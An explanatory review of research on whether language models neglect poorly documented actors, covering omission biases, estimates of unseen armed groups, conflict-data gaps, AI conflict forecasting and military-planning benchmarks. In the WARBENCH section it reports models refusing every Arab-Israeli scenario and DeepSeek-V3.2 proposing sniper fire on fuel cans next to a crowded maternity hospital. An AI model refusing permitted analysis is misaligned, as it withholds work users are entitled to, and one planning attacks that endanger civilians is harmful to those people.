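Stating the probability in words doesn't solve this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models turn probability words into percentages, and their numbers for pairs of opposite words didn't add up to 100, just as people's don't. If a planner calls a courier network "unlikely", the commander also can't tell whether it means 15% or 1%.

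### The fault-tree experiment

People have to think of the couriers before they can apply Bayes' rule to them, and people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with the car diagram that Heuer later described to intelligence analysts. The diagram was a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the results.

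Students imagined 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and estimated how many were due to each branch of a tree of possible causes. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Some students saw only three of the six branches, plus the seventh category. Everyone was told that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

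Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under other problems and another 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under other problems, but they put only 14% there. The researchers also tried removing the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, and repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

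| Group | Branches removed | Put under "other" | Should have put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. Among students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Similarly, leaving the couriers off a list of threats could make the navy look more dangerous without any new evidence about it. Slovic and colleagues report that in a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. If the same holds for threats, a planner working from an incomplete list might underestimate the chance that anyone closes the port.

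The groups were small, and the "correct" shares came from other people's guesses about cars, not from repair records. People may also have trusted the diagram because they reasonably assumed that a chart of a car's main problems would not leave out the ignition. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate this explanation, which they call credibility, from ambiguity and availability (how easily the missing causes come to mind). *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still adjusted too little, which fits the results for the mechanics.

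Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) uses 126 fault trees, averaging 140 nodes each, to test whether models can trace a malfunction through a tree, not whether they notice a missing branch.

The closest result comes from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), in which separate AI components each estimated the chance of one outcome from a set where only one could happen. One set covered whether the American AI startup with the largest stock-market launch of 2026 would work on infrastructure, models, applications or something else. The four estimates added up to 250%. The students with the car diagram could not make this mistake, because they were instructed to make their numbers add up to 100. A planner that gives each threat to a separate agent could easily make it. Scaling the estimates down to 100% would correct the total, but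 would not show whether "something else" had received enough.

There is better evidence that models have trouble noticing gaps in a text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what had been removed from a document. They did poorly, especially when less was missing, but did much better when a placeholder marked each cut. One suggested explanation is that a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the parts of a text relevant to the next word, has nothing to pick out where text is missing. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

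Placeholders would not help a planner, because anyone who knew where to put one would already know about the couriers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that check medical notes. These systems are better at catching a false statement than a missing one. Of the suspected errors that were reported, a verification panel upheld 32% of the wrong doses but only 6% of the omissions.

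An automated search for better instructions for these medical checkers produced useful ones that made the checker work through a list of items and look for each one. This turns a search for gaps into a series of ordinary questions. A planner could do the same with the things that any armed group needs, such as money, food, ammunition, recruits and a way to pass orders. For the militia above the port, the planner would find no answer to "how do its orders arrive?" and could report this as a gap. It could do so without having heard of the couriers, as long as somebody had put orders on the list.

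### Estimating how many groups nobody has seen

A planner can sometimes use the pattern of what it has found to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose analysts have attributed 200 attacks to named groups. Thirty groups appear once, ten appear twice, and a few well-known groups account for the other 150 attacks. The large number of groups that appear only once suggests that other groups have not appeared yet.

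The Good–Turing method puts a number on this. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. In its simplest form:

chance that the next attack comes from an unseen group = groups seen once ÷ total attacks

Here that is 30/200, or 15%. The estimate works because if we remove one of the 200 attacks at random, its perpetrator will be missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the thirty groups that appear once, which has a 30 in 200 chance. If the next attack is like a random one of the attacks so far, there is the same chance that its perpetrator will be new.

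The number of unseen groups is harder to estimate. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a minimum in 1984, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

unseen groups = (groups seen once)² ÷ (2 × groups seen twice)

This gives 900/20, or 45 groups. The formula is easiest to derive if every group attacks at random and at the same low rate. If *r* is the average number of recorded attacks per group over the period, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, implies that the number of groups seen twice is *r*/2 times the number seen once. That ratio is 10/30 here, so *r* is 2/3. The distribution also implies that the number seen once is *r* times the number never seen, so the number never seen is 30 divided by 2/3, or 45.

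Real groups attack at very different rates, as the 150 attacks by well-known groups show. These differences raise the expected number of unseen groups above the formula's result, so 45 is a rough minimum. The standard error is about 23 groups for Chao's estimate and about 3 percentage points for the 15%.

Both methods assume that attacks are independent draws from a stable population and that analysts attribute each one correctly. Armed groups break these assumptions in several ways, particularly in how they use names. Ten small groups might claim their attacks under the name of one famous movement, or one group might invent a new name for each attack. The table shows how ten such attacks would change the estimates.

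| | Groups seen once | Groups seen twice | Next attacks from unseen groups | Unseen groups, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 10 | 15% | 45 |
| Ten of the groups seen once share a name | 20 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| A well-known group uses ten new names, once each | 40 | 10 | 20% | 80 |

A search agent could add errors of its own. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), which tests agents on compiling complete lists, found that they often list one entity more than once because they fail to recognise it under different names. In a count of armed groups, each unrecognised spelling of a militia's name might look like another group seen once, and Chao's estimate would rise sharply.

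*DeepSearchQA* also points out that agents have to decide when a list is complete without any signal that it is. Good–Turing estimation could help. If 30 of the last 200 mentions in an agent's documents were of groups it had seen only once, the agent should probably keep reading, and if only 2 were, it could consider stopping. But search engines don't return random documents. An agent that kept retrieving articles about the same few famous groups would soon have very few groups it had seen only once, and might stop long before finding the obscure ones.

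Concealment is harder to correct for than duplicate names. If a group never claims its attacks and analysts never trace them, it adds nothing to either count, so neither formula can account for it. The 15% estimate covers only attributed attacks. If a third of all attacks remain unattributed, unseen groups could be responsible for much more than 15% of the total.

The couriers don't carry out attacks, so even a perfect record of attacks would leave them out. To estimate how many networks like theirs exist, analysts would need a sample in which couriers could appear, such as arrests at checkpoints or seizures of cash on the hill roads.

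## Forecasts for conflicts with little news coverage

Estimates of unseen armed groups depend on records of attacks, which include only the attacks somebody reports. War researchers mostly rely on databases compiled from such reports. Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) read news stories and reports from aid groups and international bodies, and count the deaths they can tie to a conflict. ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, also records protests and updates its data weekly. Researchers can use these databases to check whether language models' assessments of danger differ between famous and neglected wars, but the check is complicated because the databases also depend on news coverage.

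### What the record misses

US-led forces in Afghanistan logged almost all insurgent attacks for their own use, which gave researchers a rare chance to see which attacks the news missed. Only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents launched in 2008 appeared in the international news, according to work by the political scientist Nils Weidmann cited in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024). Weidmann's *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2015) found that attacks were more likely to make the news in areas with mobile-phone coverage. Phone coverage therefore seemed to increase violence in data taken from the news, but this effect disappeared in the military's data.

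Researchers disagree about how much this distorts findings elsewhere. Weidmann reports that the apparent effect of phones in Africa also weakens for deadlier attacks, which reporters rarely miss. The political scientists Florian Hollenbach and Jan Pierskalla found that the effect stayed about the same.

When attacks do reach the news, the reports are fairly accurate about casualties but less accurate about location. Weidmann compared news and military accounts of 1,077 deadly clashes and summarised the results for the political science site Good Authority. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties about half the time, and the news did not generally exaggerate or understate it. Only about half of the reported locations were within 15 km of the true place, and the errors grew with distance from populated areas. An attack in the hills above the port might therefore go unreported, or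 be recorded in the database under the wrong valley.

Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP staff how many people had probably died in an incident, given the number of deaths recorded. Their answers imply that an incident with one recorded death actually killed about two people on average, and an incident with 100 recorded deaths killed about 130. These estimates are informed guesses and cover only reported incidents.

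Counts of recent violence are especially incomplete. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's African data every week for almost a year. On 30 June 2024, the database held 445 events for the week that began on 17 June. By December, it held 870 for the same week. A planner that compared the newest week with earlier ones would have seen a sudden drop in violence that never happened. Deadlier events entered the database sooner, but events in countries with heavy government censorship tended to enter it later, so the false drop probably lasts longer in those countries.

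### A test across 22 countries

The closest existing test of coverage and threat judgement together is by Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. It measures how well covered a country's violence is by an attention ratio:

attention ratio = average monthly news articles ÷ average monthly conflict events

The articles are English-language stories about conflict from GDELT, a database that indexes news from around the world, and the events come from ACLED. Between January 2020 and February 2026, the ratio of articles to events ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, about 220 times as high. Nemkova sorted 22 countries into three groups. Seven were under-covered, with a ratio of 2 or less: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Four were over-covered, with a ratio above 10: Belarus, Iran, Israel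 and Poland. The other eleven, including Ukraine and Sudan, were in between.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o received only the name of a country and the dates, and had to predict whether violence would escalate in a given month. Escalation meant that conflict deaths exceeded 130% of a recent two-week baseline. The test set had 660 cases, 30 for each country, and 132 of them were escalations.

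Nemkova compared them with three simple methods. The first always predicted escalation. The second predicted it whenever deaths in the latest two weeks were more than 30% higher than in the previous two. The third was a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of numbers into a probability. It used eleven features of the recent violence, such as total deaths and whether deaths were rising, but no country names.

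The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) and recall (the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. The table gives the number of escalations each forecaster predicted, with the number of correct ones in brackets. These counts, and the overall F1 of the rising-deaths rule, follow from the published precision and recall.

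| Forecaster | Under-covered: 210 cases, 53 escalations | Middle: 330 cases, 74 escalations | Over-covered: 120 cases, 5 escalations | F1 for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 210 (53) | 330 (74) | 120 (5) | 0.333 |
| Rising-deaths rule | 63 (21) | 65 (19) | 21 (3) | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 210 (53) | 211 (55) | 35 (2) | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 145 (32) | 128 (36) | 0 (0) | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 117 (34) | 117 (39) | 22 (5) | 0.402 |

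Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases, and GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 over-covered cases. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecast conflicts. *Invisible Conflicts*, a workshop version of the study, reports less extreme figures, with the models correctly predicting 92% of escalations in under-covered countries and 23% in over-covered ones.

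### Too many alarms in neglected countries

The models predicted far too many escalations in under-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted escalation in 69% of those cases and Llama in all of them, but it happened in 25%. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of a country at war. If they had instead overlooked danger because of the sparse coverage, they should have predicted too few escalations.

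Poor coverage may not cause the stereotype, though. Llama also predicted escalation every month in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, and Israel has the highest attention ratio. It never predicted escalation in Colombia, Lebanon or Poland. These predictions match countries' reputations for war more closely than their news coverage, although Lebanon, which had eight escalations, is an exception.

Part of the result also comes from how the attention ratio is defined. It divides by the number of conflict events, so it tends to be low for violent countries and high for peaceful ones. Belarus and Poland count as over-covered largely because they had hardly any conflict. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country, but it landed in the middle group because it also had 266,664 events. A language model learns from the articles regardless of how many events they cover, so the total amount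 of text would be a better measure of documentation.

GPT-4o's score of zero in the over-covered group depends on five missed escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. It correctly predicted no escalation in the other 115 cases, but F1 does not count such predictions. A forecaster who always predicted no escalation would have been right in 80% of all 660 cases and still scored zero. Even the logistic regression, which did best, predicted 256 escalations, almost twice as many as there were.

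When GPT-4o predicted no escalation, escalation happened anyway in 32% of under-covered cases, 19% of middle cases and 4% of over-covered cases. Its "no" was therefore least reliable in the under-covered countries, as legibility bias would predict, even though the model predicted escalation too often there overall. But these results don't show whether GPT-4o was poorly calibrated, because Nemkova asked for yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. A "no" might have meant a 2% chance of escalation in Poland and a 45% chance in Yemen, and those estimates could have been accurate.

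The scoring, like the data behind it, depends on violence being reported. If a massacre in South Sudan went unreported, ACLED would show a quiet month and a correct alarm would count as false. Some of the models' forecasts for neglected countries may therefore have been correct but scored as wrong.

This evidence is about countries, but a planner has to judge actors. A model could correctly predict more deaths in Yemen without identifying which armed group would cause them. It could also have a lot of information about the war in Ukraine as a whole but none about a particular village defence unit there.

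### What the regression knew

The regression had much more information than the language models. Its eleven features included deaths in the two-week baseline, while the models had to predict whether deaths would exceed 130% of that baseline without seeing it. The baseline matters because a return to normal can count as an escalation. If a country usually has 100 conflict deaths a fortnight but had only 60 in the last one, anything above 78 is an escalation, so somebody who knows about the lull should expect one. The regression had also learned from 968 earlier cases how often deaths rose after each kind of month.

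A forecaster given only a country's name and a date cannot spot a lull. Unless it remembers that month, it can hardly do better than give the same answer for a country every time, which is the behaviour Nemkova criticises. Most of the test months came after the models' training data ended, so the models had little to remember. The regression shows that recent violence helps to predict escalation, but not that a language model given the same numbers would fail.

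Both models were also old when the study appeared, and each answered every question only once. Nemkova acknowledges that models that reason at length before answering might behave differently.

### Adding event counts

Nemkova then gave the models evidence in the form of conflict event counts for each of three earlier months. Llama's overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. Scores rose only in the over-covered group. Nemkova concludes that supplying evidence cannot fix the problem, because the models misinterpret it. For example, a count of 200 events means something different in Myanmar, where violence is constant, than in South Sudan, where it comes in bursts.

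The evidence was thin, however. The counts covered events and not deaths, although the question was about deaths. They also stopped before the most recent period, which the regression could see. And F1 makes the damage look worse than it was. In the under-covered countries, the counts changed Llama's answers as follows:

| Llama in under-covered countries | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
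| Escalations predicted | 210 | 70 |
| False alarms | 157 | 49 |
| Escalations missed | 0 | 32 |
| All answers that were right | 25% | 61% |
| F1 | 0.403 | 0.342 |

Whether this is a decline depends on how much harm each type of error does. An aid agency might prefer the constant alarm if missing a crisis would lead to deaths, but a commander with a few patrols to send out could not use it.

Nemkova is right that the models made poor use of the counts. GPT-4o raised 43 alarms in the under-covered countries and 8 were correct, while picking 43 cases at random would have given about 11 correct alarms. With the counts, GPT-4o no longer made blanket predictions, but it was no better at telling months with escalations from ordinary ones. The results were better in Myanmar, the least covered country, where both models still caught all three escalations with the counts, and false alarms fell from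 27 to 6 for Llama and to 2 for GPT-4o. But in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Llama went from catching all seven escalations to none. Each country has too few cases to explain the difference, but these results do not fit a rule that evidence makes forecasts worse wherever coverage is poor.

### Richer evidence

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) had already tested GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA-2 with a fuller set of evidence. The models labelled each month in five countries as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, first from memory and then with a summary of three months of news, measures of its tone, and weekly death counts.

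With the evidence, GPT-4's average F1 across the labels rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in Sudan and from 0.16 to 0.20 in Iran, but fell from 0.12 to 0.10 in Somalia. Its estimates of deaths improved greatly for Iran and worsened somewhat for Somalia. Nemkova and colleagues suggest that the articles retrieved for Somalia may have been sparse or unreliable. If so, retrieval helps least where there is the least coverage, and one would fear the same for the militia above the port.

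Two or three countries are too few to establish that, and the published figures have problems. The text reports an improvement in Ethiopia, but the results there are the same with and without evidence. GPT-4's results for Israel with evidence are also identical to LLaMA-2's results without it.

A later experiment shows that forecasts depend heavily on how a model uses its evidence. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o again, using 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. Each prompt included detailed conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. GPT-4o still predicted no escalation in almost every case. It correctly predicted 1 of the 65 escalations, for an F1 of 0.028.

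In a second step, the model named the main weakness in its evidence, such as conflicting sources, and received a matching instruction, such as to compare the sources one by one. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.328 and Llama's rose from 0.278 to 0.379. The choice of instruction may not have mattered much, since GPT-4o did slightly better, at 0.345, when the weakness was picked at random.

These large gains came without any change in the evidence, which weakens the claim that nothing done at the time of the forecast can help. They are less impressive when compared with predicting escalation every time, which would have scored 0.347 on these cases, above every GPT-4o result and within the margin of error of Llama's best. Nemkova and Indukuri do not report this baseline. On twelve other countries, the second step brought no significant improvement.

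The results for Myanmar also cast doubt on the idea of a fixed stereotype. Llama had predicted escalation every month when given only the country's name. When given the statistics but no second step, it missed all eight escalations in each of three runs. The two tasks differed somewhat, but a model with a fixed association between Myanmar and escalation should not have missed every one.

### Newer forecasters

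AI systems have become much better at forecasting in general. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system whose performance on the ForecastBench test was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The comparison does not separate well-covered subjects from obscure ones, so it does not show how well the system would forecast a war that few reporters cover.

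More news does not always help newer models either. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models questions from prediction markets, with and without ten news excerpts. On the 25 geopolitical questions, GPT-5 got 84% right in both conditions. With the excerpts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each answered one fewer question correctly and GPT-4.1 answered three fewer, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

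One of the paper's examples does resemble legibility bias. The model was asked whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. Without news, it correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. It then read news excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and is more prominent in search results. The model switched to the trucking show and answered incorrectly. A planner could make the same mistake with a militia that shares its name with a more famous movement.

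*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the war that broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, after their training data ended. The models answered questions at 11 points in the first days of the war, using the news published up to that point. Their answers often relied more on military deployments and incentives than on political rhetoric. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political situations with many actors. This may be because shipping and oil are better documented, or because the political questions were harder.

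By the last time point in their study, Li and colleagues had collected 1,787 articles from major outlets, more than would fit in a prompt. Few neglected wars get close to that much coverage, so good results in this study are weak evidence of how well the same models would forecast one.

Nemkova recommends that researchers report forecasting results separately for each level of coverage, which would take almost no extra work and would at least expose such gaps. F1 is a poor measure for comparing those levels. Always predicting escalation scored 0.403 in the under-covered group and 0.080 in the over-covered group, because escalations were more common in the under-covered group. Researchers could instead ask for probabilities and check their calibration at each level of coverage.

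### Changing only the name of a place

Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of coverage. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, avoided this problem by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the place name. They showed 27 current models satellite images taken before and after 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. No prompt mentioned a disaster, but some named the place where the image was taken, and others named a control place with no well-known disaster in its past.

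| Place named in the prompt | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The disaster's location | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Models therefore raised false alarms when a name was linked to a disaster, and missed damage they would otherwise have reported when it was not. A reputation for war may have caused similar false alarms in Nemkova's test. In the ten models where Chen and colleagues could measure it, the false-alarm effect was larger for disasters that the models knew more about.

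The second effect looks more like the neglect that legibility bias implies. But Chen and colleagues chose the control places only for having no famous disaster, so even a well-documented, peaceful city would have qualified. The experiment also deliberately made the names uninformative, whereas in practice a place's history can be a reasonable clue.

The names affected the models' decisions as well as their descriptions. In one task, the models saw images of an intact site and a damaged site and had one rescue team to send. They sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster's name and the damaged site had the control name than when the names were swapped.

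## Irregular opponents in tests of military reasoning

If a place name can change where a model sends a rescue team, a test of military judgement should hide the names. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *WARBENCH*, which has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, by replacing the countries with labels such as "Nation A". Nine models planned for one side in each scenario, and all nine did worse in insurgencies than in wars between states. This is fairly good evidence that models make worse decisions when irregular forces are involved, but much weaker evidence that a lack of documentation is the reason.

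### The scores

Each model read a long description of a battle and wrote its own plan. A plan could earn up to 10 points: 3 for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces well, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting its own troops. Three language models marked every plan, and Li and colleagues averaged the marks and rescaled them from 0 to 1. The table shows scores for four of the nine models.

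| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between states (19) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Civil war (55) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Insurgency (50) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Hybrid or "grey zone" conflict (12) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Forces up to 2:1 (32) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Forces 2:1 to 3:1 (33) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
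| Forces above 3:1 (71) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The other five models showed the same order. The gap between interstate wars and insurgencies was 0.12 for each of the three proprietary models and 0.16 to 0.18 for the six open ones, which were weaker overall. The gap may therefore be smaller still in models released since the test in January and February 2026.

Li and colleagues think the gap probably comes from the training text, which is full of formal military doctrine and well-documented wars between states. Insurgents often wear no uniform, and some are children or old people, so the standard templates for assessing threats don't fit them.

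### Is documentation the reason?

Removing the names did not fully disguise the armies, so models could still have favoured a famous one. One sample scenario, based on the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, still mentions T-55 tanks, Mi-24 helicopters and rebels who crossed 600 kilometres of desert to attack a presidential palace. The proprietary models refused all the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues treat this as a flaw in how developers train models to refuse, but the models would almost certainly have had to recognise the conflict to single it out.

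They also discarded every scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. To find these, they gave models the opening of a scenario and checked whether the continuation matched the historical record, and they ran a statistical test for memorisation on the open models. The precaution was sensible, but it probably removed some of the best-documented wars. The remaining scenarios would then differ less in how well they are documented, which would make the benchmark less useful for studying the effect of documentation.

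Familiar doctrine could still explain the gap, even if no model recognised anyone, because models are trained on a great deal of writing about how one armoured division should attack another. But people have written a lot about irregular war too. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that faculty gave four models the oral exam that senior officers take after their core courses, and all four passed. Asked who was behind the US counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq, Claude Opus 4.6 named David Petraeus, David Kilcullen and John Nagl. Nagl was on the panel, but the model had apparently not identified him as an examiner.

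Naming the experts is easier than planning as they would, and Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the exam does not capture the judgement a commander needs. One panel also noticed that ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory, which mostly concerns states. Models have evidently learned some counterinsurgency doctrine but may not use it as readily as deterrence theory.

The simplest rival explanation is that irregular conflicts are harder. Force ratio affected scores more than conflict type did, and irregular wars tend to be lopsided. Li and colleagues report the two effects separately, so force ratio alone might account for both. The table below uses an invented mix of force ratios that matches all the published totals. Its predicted scores assume that conflict type has no effect of its own.

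| Conflict type | Up to 2:1 | 2:1 to 3:1 | Above 3:1 | Predicted score, Claude | Actual score, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between states | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Civil war | 9 | 20 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Insurgency | 8 | 10 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The same mix comes within 0.03 of the actual score for every model and conflict type. The real mix may be quite different, and some of the apparent effect of force ratio could be an effect of conflict type. But the published results are compatible with insurgents posing no special problem for language models. In the N'Djamena scenario, the model commands about 400 infantry against 1,500 rebels, which would be a difficult position against any enemy.

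Terrain had a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, where insurgents often fight. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the civilians, protected buildings and short lines of sight in cities.

People also find irregular war difficult. Small Wars Journal's *The Structural Biases That Undermine US Irregular Warfare* (2026) summarises an essay by Andrew Rolander, who argues that the American defence establishment fails at it because of biases in its institutional culture, including one related to measurability. If officers also scored 0.12 lower in insurgencies on the same test, the gap would be little evidence of a problem specific to language models, but Li and colleagues give no human scores for the plans.

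The samples are small too. If scores varied from one scenario to another with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 0.12 gap between interstate wars and insurgencies would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The 0.06 gap between insurgencies and hybrid conflicts would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. All nine models' scores follow the same order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the models all planned for the same 12 hybrid conflicts. If those happened to be difficult, every model would have scored badly on them.

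The judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also three of the nine models tested. A judge that favoured its own plans would raise its own overall score but would not obviously create a gap between types of war. A blind spot shared by judges and planners would be a more serious problem, because a plan for the port that overlooked the couriers would lose no marks if the judges overlooked them too. Li and colleagues compared model judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but the comparison covered breaches of the laws of war, not whether a plan had picked the right targets.

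### Irregular forces described in full

The N'Djamena scenario gives the model detailed information about the rebels. They are a coalition of three desert militias under competing warlords, aged 15 to 45, with little training in city fighting. They talk over unencrypted commercial radios, drive light trucks with heavy machine guns, and carry spare fuel in cans strapped to the outside. Although the rebels are irregular, the prompt makes them as legible as the government's troops, so a bad plan against them cannot come from a lack of information about them.

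DeepSeek-V3.2's plan did use these details. It called for sending a false order over the rebels' radios, warning of a helicopter attack, in the hope that the three militias would start shooting at each other. Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know helicopters could not make such an attack in a dust storm. The plan also turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into sniper teams and had them shoot at fuel cans next to a crowded maternity hospital.

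The model wrote that its plan relied on the rebels behaving irrationally, but called this "a sound bet" given their composition and command structure. It underrated the rebels, apparently because they were disorganised, even though it had read about them at length. In the terms used earlier, this is a prejudice about formality, which more documentation would not necessarily correct.

Li and colleagues came closer to the problem of hidden forces when they deleted sentences from the scenarios at random. Claude Opus 4.6's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. Any planner would do worse with most of the briefing missing, but the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. When details of terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, they often based the whole decision on comparing those numbers.

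A planner that did this above the port would only count ships and militiamen. But random deletion only partly tests for legibility bias, because it is as likely to remove facts about either side or the hospital as facts about an obscure group. A better test would delete only the briefing's facts about one actor and check whether the model treated that actor as unknown or as weak.

Conflicting reports hurt performance more than missing ones did. When 40% of the tactical details contradicted each other, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48. Models tended to pick one account and ignore the rest, a choice Li and colleagues describe as arbitrary. A planner that instead consistently favored the account with the most articles behind it would always discard the police memo about the couriers.

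### Reading an opponent's habits

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested more narrowly how well models understand an opponent they can watch. Its questions came from a Chinese online wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. In one set of 420 questions, models had to judge from a player's moves whether the player liked risk and whether they wanted quick or distant rewards. Models also had to predict what a player with a given temperament would do next.

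The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1 out of 100. People with only basic knowledge of game theory scored 77.9, and two more experienced groups scored about 85. The models had particular trouble predicting players who liked risk; DeepSeek R1 scored 31.1 on them. Yin and colleagues suggest that most training text describes cautious, conventional behaviour, so models generalise badly to aggressive or unorthodox opponents.

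If correct, this explanation would be close to legibility bias, but the paper's own results count against it. A model very familiar with cautious behaviour should find cautious players easy to predict, yet all three models did even worse on questions about them, with DeepSeek R1 scoring 21.9.

The models did better at choosing their own strategy when some information was hidden. On those questions, GPT-4.1 scored 63.1, compared with 46.5 for average human players, 82.1 for experts and 93.8 for the elite group. It scored slightly lower on the full set of strategy questions, so hidden information was not an unusual weakness. A language model also marked these answers. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and results from newer models differ considerably.

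### Games with hidden cards

The best recent evidence comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which used a program to invent two-player card games with betting, so that no model could have memorised a strategy for them. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight. Players bet, may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of having to pay a chip, bet again, and may then have to choose simultaneously between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

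Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games exactly and tested ten of the models against equilibrium play, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average when the two players take turns in each seat. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the tournament in September 2026, made a choice that lost nothing in 99.1% of the decisions that could be checked. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close to perfectly the models play them.

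Current models can therefore reason about what they can't see. Given the rules of a card game, they can work out sensible odds for the hidden cards, and they don't seem to need a large body of writing about that particular game to do it.

In a further experiment, models played against fixed programs, and those given a description of the program's strategy did better by about 0.72 chips per game. On five solved games, where 0 is the worst possible response to the program and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it (sampling error can push a score above 1). The difference is a reasonable measure of how much a description of the opponent's strategy helps even when the players, cards and rules are all known. It is not evidence of bias, because a perfect player would also earn less against an unknown strategy.

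Reasoning about the opponent did not increase the models' winnings in the games that seemed to call for it. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that each match lasted a single deal and models kept no memory of earlier matches, so they could learn little about an opponent. There is much more to learn about a militia that has shelled the same docks for a year.

A model may also work something out and fail to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examined the internal activity of three open models as they played games with hidden information, including a version of poker. The researchers trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read the hidden facts from this activity. In four of five tasks, the probes recovered the facts more accurately than the models stated them when asked. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if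 they had acted on the probes' readings.

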